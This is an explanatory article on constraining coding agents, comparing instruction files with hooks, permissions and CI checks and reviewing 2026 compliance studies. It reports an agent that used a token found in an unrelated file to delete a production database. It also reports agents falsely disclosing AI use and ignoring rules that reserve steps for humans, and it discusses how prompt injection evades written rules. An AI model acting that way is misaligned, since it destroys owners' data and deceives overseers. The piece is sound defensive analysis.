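# Written instructions and enforced checks for constraining coding agents

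## How a coding agent receives a rule and where code can intervene

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and change software. A developer types a request, such as to fix failing tests, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it reports that the work is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI all work this way. Developers usually want the agent to follow rules about which tools to use, which parts of the system to keep separate and what never to touch.

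Developers can state a rule in two ways. They can write it as a sentence in an instruction file, commonly named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads as guidance. This text file sits in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. They can also express the rule as a check, which is any mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning that tests an action or a piece of code against the rule. The model may or may not follow the written sentence, but the check runs regardless, at least if someone has set it up properly. This difference comes from how the agent handles a request.

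### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, carries out every action on the computer. It assembles the model's context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as the whole system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment.

At the start of each cycle, the harness combines the vendor's general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the developer's request into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model answers with prose or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or editing a file. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again.

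Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short session in which a developer asks Claude to fix the failing tests for a login module. Claude first asks to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. Claude then asks for the two relevant files. In its third reply, it edits one of them and asks to run the tests again, and they pass. Its fourth reply announces the fix and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, where a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

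The model sends every command to the harness as a request, which the harness can refuse. The loop stops when the model stops requesting tools, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the stopping criterion as Claude's own judgement that it has completed the task or needs more context. Unless a developer adds a check, nothing compares that judgement with the state of the code.

### The instruction file is text in the context

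An instruction file enters this loop at the first step, as text in the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message placed after the vendor's system prompt. Bolin describes Codex's prompt as a list of messages, each with a role that sets how much weight the model should give it. The roles, in descending order of weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gives the project's instructions, including the contents of any AGENTS.md file, the user role, which is also the role of messages typed into the chat.

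The harness does not parse the sentences in an instruction file. After loading "never use npm", it will still run an npm command if its permission settings allow it. The rule can take effect only if the model connects it with the current step while also processing source code, test output and the request. Anthropic calls the file's contents "context, not enforced configuration" and does not promise strict compliance.

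The text also has to be in the agent's context, which is not guaranteed. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md, so a team that keeps its rules in AGENTS.md must import or link that file. Claude Code reads the main file when a session starts and, according to Anthropic's help pages, does not reread it on every turn, so a rule added mid-session may not reach that session. Instruction files in subfolders load only when the agent reads something in that folder. When the harness compacts the conversation, replacing a long history with a summary to free up space, these files drop out and return only when the agent next reads a file in their folder.

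### Five rules for an invented shop

Imagine a small web shop, invented for illustration, with a web interface, a database of customers and orders, and a coding agent that does much of the programming. Its instruction file contains five rules, also invented:

1. Use pnpm, never npm. Both programs install packages of third-party JavaScript code, but each keeps its own record of the exact versions, and the two records can drift apart.
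2. Interface code must not import database code. The code that draws a page should ask an intermediate layer for the data.
3. Never delete production data without approval. "Production" is the live system, with real orders in it.
4. Never write customer data to logs. Logs are running records of what a program does, and many people can usually read them.
5. Do not add abstractions the task does not need. An agent that is asked for one discount code should not build a general framework for promotions.

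These five sentences have equal standing in the file, but breaches of them first become visible at quite different times, which determines where code could catch each one.

### Five points where code can act

Suppose the owner asks the agent to add gift cards to the shop. The harness can run a check at three points during the work, and checks can run at two more points outside the harness.

**Before a tool call.** The agent proposes an npm command to install a library for generating card numbers. Before running it, the harness can check the exact command against a permission rule, a configured pattern that allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for approval. The harness can also run a hook, a handler that starts automatically at a set point in the agent's work. If either check refuses, the command doesn't run and the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call.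 Anthropic notes that Claude then typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. In the shop, the obvious alternative is pnpm, so the agent can learn the rule from the refusal. A hook can also change the command before it runs. An example in Cursor's *Hooks* replaces one npm command with a stricter one.

For the third rule, this moment matters more than any later one inside the harness because the data still exists. But the harness has only the request to check, and a command that starts a maintenance script, for example, doesn't show which tables the script will empty. A sandbox sets operating-system limits on the files and network addresses that the agent's processes can reach. It covers part of that gap because the limits stay in force while the script runs.

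**After a tool call.** Once the agent has edited a file, code can examine the result. If a page of the gift-card interface now imports the database module, a check can report it within seconds, while the model is still working on that file. The check can't undo the action, as Anthropic's guide to hooks states, so it comes too late to prevent a deletion. The guide also notes that a hook set to run after the file-editing tool will not run when the agent writes the same file through a shell command.

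**When the agent says it is done**, the harness can hold its final message, run the tests or scan every changed file, and send the agent back to work if something is wrong. This check suits rules about the change as a whole, which several edits can break together even if none does alone. In Claude Code, however, the signal that triggers the check fires whenever the model finishes responding, even if the agent has only stopped halfway to ask the owner how long a gift card should stay valid. The check therefore has to handle unfinished work.

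Code can intervene when an agent makes a commit, which records a set of changes in the project's history. Before recording the commit, Git, the version-control program, can run a pre-commit check, a script that can refuse it. The script can inspect the whole proposed change, and the same script applies whether the commit comes from Claude Code, Codex or a person.

**In CI or at the service being called.** In continuous integration (CI), a server runs checks against every proposed change. These checks run on the submitted code, away from the agent's machine, so a missing or disabled hook on that machine doesn't affect them. The service an agent calls can also enforce a rule. If the agent's account has no permission to delete orders in the shop's database, the database refuses the deletion whichever script or tool sent it. For some tools, this is the main protection left. Bolin explains that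 Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol) must enforce their own guardrails.

Checking the fourth rule may involve several of these points. A new line that writes to the log is visible as soon as the agent edits the file, but whether the variable in that line holds a card number or a customer's address may become clear only when the program runs, in a test or at the logging service that receives the text. The fifth rule is hard to check at any of the five points because code has no obvious way to compute whether an abstraction was needed.

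### Which agents have hooks

Commit checks and CI are much older than coding agents, but the points inside the harness where code can intervene are recent. Instruction files came before hooks, with CLAUDE.md in use from early 2025 alongside similar files for other tools. Anthropic added hooks to Claude Code later that year, and its *Hooks reference* now lists more than thirty events that can trigger one. Cursor followed with hooks in beta in version 1.7. Chacon, writing on GitButler's blog, counted six hook points in that beta, including one before a shell command but none before a file edit.

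Google introduced hooks in Gemini CLI in January 2026 (Palencia, Wotherspoon and Patel, 2026, *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks*). Codex gained an experimental version in March. Its only events were the start of a session, the submission of a prompt and the end of the agent's work (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive*), so a Codex hook could not yet stop an npm command. OpenAI declared the feature stable in April, according to *v0.124 Hooks Migration Guide* (Vaughan, 2026), and OpenAI's *Hooks* documents events before and after tool calls. The designs are now similar enough that Cursor can load hooks written for Claude Code. Smaller agents have copied the pattern. Firebender, for example, offers nearly the same events as Cursor.

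Hooks may not cover everything the agent does. OpenAI calls the hook that runs before a tool call a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, because it intercepts only the simpler shell commands and the agent can often do the same work another way. Codex also skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, unless an administrator manages it. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes start in a read-only environment where no hooks run. In mid-2026, a user tested Google's newer agent, Antigravity, and found that hooks ran in the command-line tool but not in the code editor or the desktop app (*Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks*, Google developer forum). That is one user's test, and Google may have changed the behavior since, so it is worth repeating the test on your own setup, which takes a few minutes.

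### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Vendors often call hooks deterministic, which can mean that the check always runs when its triggering event occurs, or that fixed code computes its verdict, so the same input gives the same answer. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains that the harness triggers every hook deterministically, but that two of the five hook types it lists use a model to make the decision. A check can have either property, both or neither, as the shop's rules show.

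| | Fixed code computes the verdict | A model gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **The check always runs** | A hook refuses every npm command | A hook asks a model whether the change adds a needless abstraction |
| **The check runs only if the agent chooses** | The instruction file tells the agent to run an import checker | The instruction file tells the agent to review its own work for needless abstractions |

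The import checker in the lower row is a linter, a program that examines source code for forbidden patterns without executing it. The rule still depends on the model, which is easy to miss because the linter's verdicts are strict. The linter runs only if the model follows an instruction in a text file. Running the same linter from a hook or in CI removes that dependence without changing its verdicts.

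A model-judged check, at the top right, has the opposite weakness. It runs without the agent having to start it, but its judgment can be wrong and may differ for the same change on another day. Claude Code and Cursor offer such hooks. According to its May 2026 documentation, Codex accepted the setting but skipped the hook. Anthropic classes hooks that call a web address as deterministic. The call is deterministic, but the server that answers it may well use a model.

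A computed verdict can still be wrong if the code that computes it is flawed. The sample hook that Palencia and colleagues published to keep secrets out of source files refuses any edit containing the word "password", which would stop the shop's agent from writing an ordinary login form. It would be easy to make a more basic mistake when enforcing the shop's first rule, because a script that refuses every command containing the letters "npm" will also refuse every pnpm command.

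## How often agents follow written rules

Whether the shop needs a check for each of its five rules depends partly on how often the agent would follow them without one. The compliance rate is the number of times the agent followed a rule divided by the number of times the rule applied. Guides to Claude Code often put it at about 80%. Researchers who measured it in 2026 found rates from 0% to above 90%, depending on the model and on what the rule required.

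### The 80% figure

People tend to cite a figure of about 80% adherence to written instructions when arguing for hooks. *Hooks for the non-negotiables*, a page of tips on Claude Code, says the number "floats around the team and community guides". ShiZhen AI, in *Boost Claude.md Compliance to 100% with 8 Essential Hooks*, repeats it as "roughly 80%" and attributes the shortfall to context length, task complexity and other random factors. Neither page names a study, a model or a set of tasks. The figure may come from a real measurement, but no source for it has turned up.

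The figure happens to be close to some measured averages. In *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight models passed between 79.75% and 85.64% of the individual checks on their coding tasks. In *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), the compliance rate was 79.1% for rules in project files such as CLAUDE.md. This match doesn't validate the figure, because such an average depends on which rules it includes. The rate in *Harness-IF* was 90.6% for rules that only state a preference and 70.9% for rules about the agent's output, so a different mix of rules would have changed the average even with the same models.

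### Rules the agent would have kept anyway

An agent can comply with a rule that had no effect on it. If the shop's repository already contains pnpm's record of package versions, the agent may notice that file and use pnpm without being told to. Counting this as obedience overstates the effect of the written instruction.

*Harness-IF*, a benchmark from a group at ByteDance, is meant to separate the two. Huang and colleagues built a library of 642 rules, starting from instruction files and contributor guides in public projects. They wrote 60 multi-turn coding tasks and gave the agent 25 to 35 rules per task, spread over the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files and user messages. Not every rule applied, since a rule about branch names, for example, can be tested only if the agent creates a branch. Twelve models worked through all the tasks three times, and 256 rules were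 judged at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest compliance rate at 85.9%, and StepFun 3.5 the lowest at 72.1%.

The group ran tasks with the rule withheld on nine model versions to find out what models do by default, and counted a behavior as the default if at least five of the nine showed it. A rule goes against the default if models tend to break it when they aren't given it. On those rules, compliance rates fell to between 66.1% and 78.6%. All twelve models did worse on them than on the full set, by 5.8 points on average.

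That gap looks modest, partly because the full set includes the same rules. Rules against the default supplied just over half of all the verdicts, and they score about 12 points lower than the rest of the set. This is probably the more useful number for a developer, because people tend to write a rule down after the agent has done the wrong thing, so instruction files fill up with rules that go against the default.

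The labels are less reliable than they first appear. Only 44.1% of the verdicts on rules against the default are based on labels from runs with the rule withheld. Another 46.5% are based on labels that the group had assigned by other means, and the origin of the remaining 9.4% is unknown. When the group used only the labels from the withheld-rule runs, the average gap between these rules and the full set roughly doubled, to 11.8 points. The doubtful labels may therefore obscure part of the effect, though they could also be wrong in ways that nobody can now reconstruct.

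One failure that Huang and colleagues describe resembles a breach of the shop's fifth rule. Two agents, given a task that invited an explanation, produced an extra documentation file although a rule explicitly forbade it. An agent building gift cards faces a similar temptation to build a general framework for promotions.

### What agents leave out

Of the 8,440 failures in *Harness-IF*, 77.1% were omissions, in which the agent didn't take a required action or meet a minimum. In another 20.8%, the agent did something forbidden or went over a limit. The rest concerned preferences.

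Agents broke rules that require something far more times than rules that forbid or cap something, mostly because the first kind came up about three times as often (27,306 times versus 8,443). The failure rates were similar, at 23.8% for the first kind and 20.8% for the second.

The proportion still matters when deciding where to put a check. A hook can block an npm command, but an agent that forgets to run the tests makes no call for a hook to examine. Someone has to look for the missing step when the agent says it is done, or later. The shop's file is unusual because four of its five rules are plain prohibitions and the first is partly a prohibition.

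### How far to trust the percentages

Another language model, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of these verdicts, either alone or after a first pass by fixed code. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge 200 verdicts. Both models gave a clear answer on 116, and they agreed on 62.1% of those.

Agreement between the two judges was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.163. Changing the judge moved individual models' pass rates by amounts ranging from 40 points down to 33 points up, though the samples were small. An earlier comparison between human labels and a slightly different version of the automatic judge had a higher kappa of 0.515, with 69.0% agreement.

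So the 85.9% figure depends on one judge, and a different judge might have produced a much higher or lower one. The group also chose its 60 tasks from a pool of 80 partly because they showed differences between the models, which ordinary tasks may not do as well. The comparison between kinds of rule is more reliable. Fixed code alone computed about 5,000 of the verdicts, and in that subset all twelve models again did worse on rules that went against the default, by 13.1 points on average. The subset over-represents rules that a pattern or a command can test, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other rules, but its direction doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

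### Ten rules at once

The shop's owner wants the agent to follow every rule in the file, and a high rate per rule doesn't mean it will usually do so. Suppose ten rules apply to the gift-card task, the agent follows each of them 85.9% of the time, and breaking one doesn't change its chance of breaking another. The chance that it follows all ten is 0.859 to the tenth power, or about 22%. At 72.1% per rule, the chance drops below 4%. To follow all ten in nine tasks out of ten, the agent would have to follow each rule about 99% of the time.

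The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. *OctoBench* can test it because Ding and colleagues scored both single checks and whole tasks. They ran 217 tasks under three agents, Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Each task has an average of about 33 yes-or-no checks, which cover every source of instructions the agent saw, and a panel of three models judges them. The best scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.64% of the single checks but passed every check in only 28.11% of the tasks. The lowest scorer, Doubao-Seed-1.8, passed 79.75% of the single checks and every check in 9.66% of the tasks.

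If failures were independent, Opus 4.5 would have had a clean run in about 0.6% of tasks. That estimate is somewhat too low because some checks don't apply in every run, but even with only 20 checks per task it would be 4.5%. The observed rate is far higher, at 28.11%, so failures must be concentrated in some tasks. This clustering makes the 22% estimate for ten rules too low.

### Always or never

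Evidence from real projects suggests the opposite. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched instruction files in public repositories with the commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those files were in effect. They had a language model extract the instructions and kept those that asked for a concrete behavior and could be checked in the committed files. This excluded instructions such as "Run the linter", because the files don't show whether the agent ran it. A second model wrote a short script to check each remaining rule. After several rounds of filtering, 2,053 rules had a script and at least one commit to run it on.

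The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed most rules either always or never. They followed 54.4% of the rules in every commit where the rules applied, 37.3% in none of those commits, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

Some of that all-or-nothing pattern comes from small samples. Half the rules had three applicable commits or fewer, and 26.3% had exactly one, where compliance can only be 0% or 100%. But small samples can't explain the whole pattern. If every rule had the same 59.8% chance of being followed at each commit, only about 9% of rules with five commits would be followed every time or never. Voria and colleagues found that 86.2% of the 819 rules with five or more commits fit that pattern.

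The scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 and judged that 71.3% of them tested what the rule required. The most common fault was treating an example from the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as the requirement itself. A script with this fault marks commit after commit as a violation, so the agent appears never to follow the rule. In the worst case, faulty scripts could account for most of the 37.3%. The scripts also checked whole files without identifying which lines the agent had changed, so an old violation in a file could count against the agent each time it edited that file.

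Other errors overstate how often the agents comply. Most of the scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant to check, and filtering by file type removes only some of those cases. No one ran the agents without the rules, either, so the 54.4% must include rules the agents would have followed anyway.

Rules also differ consistently in *Harness-IF*, which broadly supports the split between rules that nearly always work and rules that nearly always fail. Huang and colleagues compared each model's rule-by-rule results with the average of all twelve models, and the correlation was 0.80 on average. Models from different companies largely fail the same rules, although the same judge scored all of them, which may inflate the agreement.

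In that case, the calculation for ten rules is wrong because it gives every rule the same chance of being followed. If an agent always follows six rules in a file of seven and never follows the other, its average compliance rate is 85.7%, almost exactly that of Opus 4.7. The calculation would give it a 34% chance of following all seven, but the real chance is zero.

Differences between rules therefore push the chance of a clean run below the simple estimate, while the bunching that Ding and colleagues found pushes it up. If an agent follows each of ten rules 85.9% of the time, the chance that it follows all ten could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 85.9%. The simple estimate of 22% is a useful warning about averages, but it doesn't reliably predict how often an agent will follow every rule in a particular file.

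### Wording and placement

If an agent doesn't follow a rule, the easiest thing to try is rewording it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much rewording can affect compliance. They took 86 coding tasks from ten repositories that already had an instruction file and added one rule as the file's last line. The rule asked the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. No model would add that comment unprompted, so compliance can't be a coincidence.

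The rule had four versions. The direct version is a plain command, and the second adds the reason that an audit system uses the marker. The conditional version begins with "If you add or modify a Python function", and the last forbids adding or changing a function without the marker comment. The agent attempted each task three times with each version, and a session counted as compliant only if every function it touched had the marker.

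| Agent and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional version asks for the same thing as the direct one, but Opus 5 followed it 14 points less often. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent first has to judge whether its action meets the condition and can overlook the rule at that step. Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b also followed the conditional version less often than the direct one. Adding a reason made no difference for Opus 5, helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Sonnet 5, so no single phrasing was best for all three models.

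The column on prohibitions probably shouldn't alarm the shop, even though most of its rules begin with "never" or "must not". "Never change a function without the comment" is a required action phrased as a double negative, whereas "never use npm" only forbids an action. In *Harness-IF*, agents broke real prohibitions slightly less often than they skipped required actions. For Opus 5, the difference between the prohibition and the direct command was also small enough to be chance.

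The experiment tests one rule, with one sentence for each style, so a gap between two columns may come from the wording of a particular sentence rather than its style. The criterion is also strict, because a single forgotten function fails the session. Still, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are the newest models in any of these studies, and the better of them failed to follow a one-line instruction in more than a fifth of sessions, so older models may not be the only reason for the lower figures in other studies.

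The 78.0% also fits poorly with the split between always and never, because it is one model's result on one rule. Opus 5 may have followed the rule reliably in most of the ten repositories the tasks come from and ignored it in a few, but Tsuchida and colleagues give no breakdown by repository. The split is best treated as a tendency with many exceptions.

A rule's position in the file may matter less than its wording. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by McMillan in which the file's length and structure, the rule's position and the presence of conflicting rules made no difference to compliance. An instruction's source may matter when it contradicts another instruction. In a small side experiment with nine older models and four pairs of conflicting style rules, Huang and colleagues found that models followed instructions in project files about as often as those in the system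 prompt or the user's message, and more often than those in descriptions of tools and skills.

### Rules that tell the agent to stop

Apart from those of the two open-weight models above, the lowest compliance rates in these studies were for rules that prevent or delay finishing a task. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 106 issues (reported problems to fix) from 49 open-source projects with written policies on AI-generated code. Some projects ban such code, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a step such as opening the pull request to a human. The researchers gave four agents an issue and a copy of the repository, then compared the agents' actions with the project's policy.

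In 118 valid runs, no agent working unaided declined a banned contribution, and in 37, none left a reserved step to a human. Disclosure rates ranged from 17% to 40%. Codex ran the required checks 4% of the time with GPT-5.3-Codex and 92% of the time with GPT-5.5.

The agents behind these zeros usually hadn't read the ban. Most of the policies were in contributor guides or templates that the harness doesn't load by itself, and the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. In 242 of the 248 violations across the 347 runs, the agent never looked at the policy. The 92% for GPT-5.5 likewise isn't evidence that it followed a written rule, since that model mostly runs the checks whether or not anyone has asked for them.

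Yang and colleagues tested the written rule more fairly by copying the exact clause into AGENTS.md, where the agent would see it. GPT-5.5 then declined the banned contribution in 3 of 30 runs. The other three models, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still never did. In another condition, an agent that had broken the policy received a message naming the clause and asking it to correct the violation. Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none. These results show that agents rarely refuse, so the claim in the paper's abstract that they never refuse under any condition is slightly too strong.

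The same message worked far better for rules that add a step. After receiving it, agents completed the required checks in 84% to 100% of the runs where they had skipped them, depending on the model. Quoting the clause beforehand had barely changed how often agents ran the checks, and Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 42% with or without it. Inspecting the finished run and telling the agent what was missing did work, and that counts as a check even if the agent then did the repair itself.

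Disclosure also improved, but some of what agents disclosed was false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI was involved.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. The results would also fit an agent that puts its user's request first, because the user had asked for a fix and the ban came from a third party. These policies also forbid the whole task. A rule such as "Never use npm" leaves the agent another way to finish, and the study gives no evidence that agents resist that kind of rule.

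The shop's third rule, which requires approval before the agent deletes production data, is closest to the policies that reserve a step for a human, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Each agent had only nine or ten valid runs, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 33.6%. There is no usable figure for runs with the clause quoted in AGENTS.md. The shop's owner also wrote both the rule and the request, so there is no conflict between user and third party. The agent may well ask for approval more often than these zeros suggest, but these runs don't show how often.

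### Testing your own rules

None of these rates will transfer to a particular repository, so a team has to test its own rules to learn how often agents follow them. Each rule needs its own tally, because a single score for the whole file is close to useless if some rules nearly always work and others nearly always fail. A file can score 86% even when agents never follow one of its rules.

Testing a rule also requires a task to which it applies. For about half of the rules for which Voria and colleagues had a working script, no commit touched the right kind of file. In the shop, testing the first rule means asking the agent for something that needs a new package, and testing the second means asking for a page that shows stored orders, since the quickest way to build it would be to import the database code directly.

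A team can test whether a rule has any effect by running the same task with the rule deleted, as Huang and colleagues did. If the agent behaves the same way, the team can cut the rule or keep it in case the next model needs it. The test is worth repeating whenever the model changes. In the experiment on wording, the rate for the same prohibition in the same agent went from 70.7% with Opus 5 to 17.3% with Sonnet 5.

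An owner can quickly spot a rule that an agent ignores. An agent that follows a rule 86% of the time would break it three times in a row in about 0.3% of cases, so after three straight violations the owner can stop counting and either rewrite the rule or replace it with an enforced check.

Showing that a rule works takes much longer. The agent with the 86% rate would pass ten trials out of ten about 22% of the time (0.86^10). Even after thirty clean runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 11.6%, by the exact 95% bound that Yang and colleagues apply to their own results with no violations. A reviewer can deal with needless abstractions in one run out of nine. But thirty clean runs are far too few for a rule against deleting production data, and few teams will do the hundreds needed to lower the bound.

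## Why developers move hard constraints into code

Many developers enforce a rule in code when breaking it would be dangerous, rather than run hundreds of tests of whether the model follows it. Their reasons vary in strength, and one applies mainly to rules that do little harm when broken.

### No acceptable failure rate

Anthropic argued in its June 2026 post on steering Claude Code that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for anything a team can never allow. Claude usually obeys written rules, according to the post, but a real guardrail has to be deterministic. Anthropic recommends hooks and permissions, and for whole organizations, settings that an administrator deploys and users can't override.

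Even an agent that follows a rule 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 occasions (1 − 0.999^1000), assuming each occasion is independent. The average compliance rates in the studies above are all well below 99.9%.

Taken literally, though, the argument also rules out hooks, because a hook that matches one spelling of a command misses others. OpenAI describes its own pre-call hook as incomplete. Fixed code still has the advantage that its failures are repeatable, so a developer can find a gap by testing and close it. A model may break a rule today that it followed yesterday because the conversation around the rule is different. That is a good reason to prefer code, but hooks don't guarantee the 100% compliance claimed in some guides.

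### Long sessions, ambiguity and planted text

Anthropic also says Claude may fail to follow a written rule under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or because of a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text planted in something the agent reads, such as a file or web page, and worded so the model treats it as an instruction. Anthropic gives no failure rates for these conditions, so the argument depends on how plausible each one is.

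How a long session affects a written rule depends partly on where the developer wrote it. Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md file after compacting a conversation, so a rule in that file stays in the context. If the developer typed the rule into the chat, the summary may leave it out. In both cases, the model has to take into account a growing amount of other text alongside the rule.

An agent can break a rule it is trying to follow if the situation is ambiguous. If the agent mistakes the production database for a test copy, "never delete production data" won't stop it from deleting the data. A hook has the same problem unless its code can tell the two databases apart. Giving the agent no access to the production database removes the need to distinguish them.

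Prompt injection is the best reason to enforce hard constraints in code. Compliance rates from ordinary work don't measure how well a model resists attack, because an attacker searches for wording that makes the model fail and may need to succeed only once. Instructions planted in a comment don't change a hook that runs fixed code, so it still blocks the same commands. The attacker might still steer the agent toward a command that the hook doesn't recognize.

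### The cost of each line

Every line in a shared CLAUDE.md file loads into every session, relevant or not. Anthropic warns that this uses up tokens, the units of text a model processes, and "dilutes adherence" to the instructions that matter. It recommends keeping the file under 200 lines.

In *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, an essay on the site of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, Kyle (2025) estimates that the best reasoning models can follow about 150 to 200 instructions with reasonable consistency, and that Claude Code's system prompt already contains about 50. As the number of instructions rises, the model gets worse at following all of them, including those at the top of the file. HumanLayer keeps its own main instruction file under 60 lines.

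Kyle concedes that the research behind these numbers isn't very rigorous, and the numbers fit poorly with the measurements above. Agents in *Harness-IF* broke a good share of their rules even though they had far fewer than 150, and McMillan found that a file's length made no difference. Dilution may well be real, but nobody has shown that it matters in a file of ordinary size.

Kyle also logged the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and found that the harness attached a note to CLAUDE.md telling the model that the contents might not be relevant and that it should respond to them only if they were. With that note, the model has a reason to disregard a file full of rules that seldom apply. Anthropic may have changed the note since November 2025.

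A written instruction always uses tokens, though a single line uses very few. A hook avoids this because its configuration stays outside the context, and typically only a refusal adds text. The shop would hardly notice the difference with five rules, but a company with hundreds might.

### Leaving mechanical work to linters

Kyle advises, "Never send an LLM to do a linter's job," because a model is slow and expensive by comparison. tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, repeated the sentence word for word less than five months later, so it hardly counts as an independent finding. The advice is still sound, because deterministic code can fully check a rule such as indentation, and a formatter can also correct the mistakes. Kyle suggests running the linter and formatter from a hook when the agent finishes and giving it any errors to fix. Agents also tend to copy the style of the surrounding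 code, so a written style rule may be unnecessary.

This argument covers rules very different from the ones Anthropic calls guardrails. An indentation rule belongs in code because the check takes almost no effort, even though a violation does little harm. A rule against deleting data belongs there even if the check takes days to build, because a violation could be ruinous.

For some rules, code can find violations but can't decide how to fix them. hamel.dev's *Claude Code Instructions for hamel-site*, the instruction file for an engineer's website, bans em dashes and spaced hyphens as punctuation. A simple search will find every em dash, but whether to replace it with a comma, a colon, a period or parentheses depends on the sentence. If the agent misses one, the result is a stray dash in a blog post.

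### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Developers who argue for guardrails can point to a case with much higher stakes. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

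The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that, it needed an API token, a string that authorizes requests to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says neither he nor his team knew it could also delete volumes.

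The agent sent a single deletion request using curl, a command-line program for making web requests. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too, so they were also deleted. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

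Railway later recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery on April 27. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back.

The two companies' accounts agree on the request, the token the agent found and the immediate deletion, but differ on other details. Crane claimed that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to one project or environment. He admits that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite.

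Before the PocketOS incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but not those deleted through its API. Eleven days before the incident, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API request (*PostgresSQL Volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and announced the change on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026).

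### What the PocketOS case can support

PocketOS did have written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against guessing and another against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane says these matched Cursor's instructions and his project's rules.

The second rule covers only Git commands, not requests to a hosting company's API. A human colleague would probably have understood the wider intention, and the agent did apply the rule to deleting a volume when it explained itself. But a hook that implemented the rule exactly as written would have blocked commands such as a forced Git push and allowed this deletion.

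Crane calls the explanation a confession and treats it as evidence of what went wrong. The model wrote it after the event, when asked why it had done something harmful. It could produce a plausible account by reading the earlier conversation, whether or not that account matched what caused the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advised caution about details the chatbot had reported about itself. The agent may really have assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. The request, which Railway also published, is much better evidence than the explanation.

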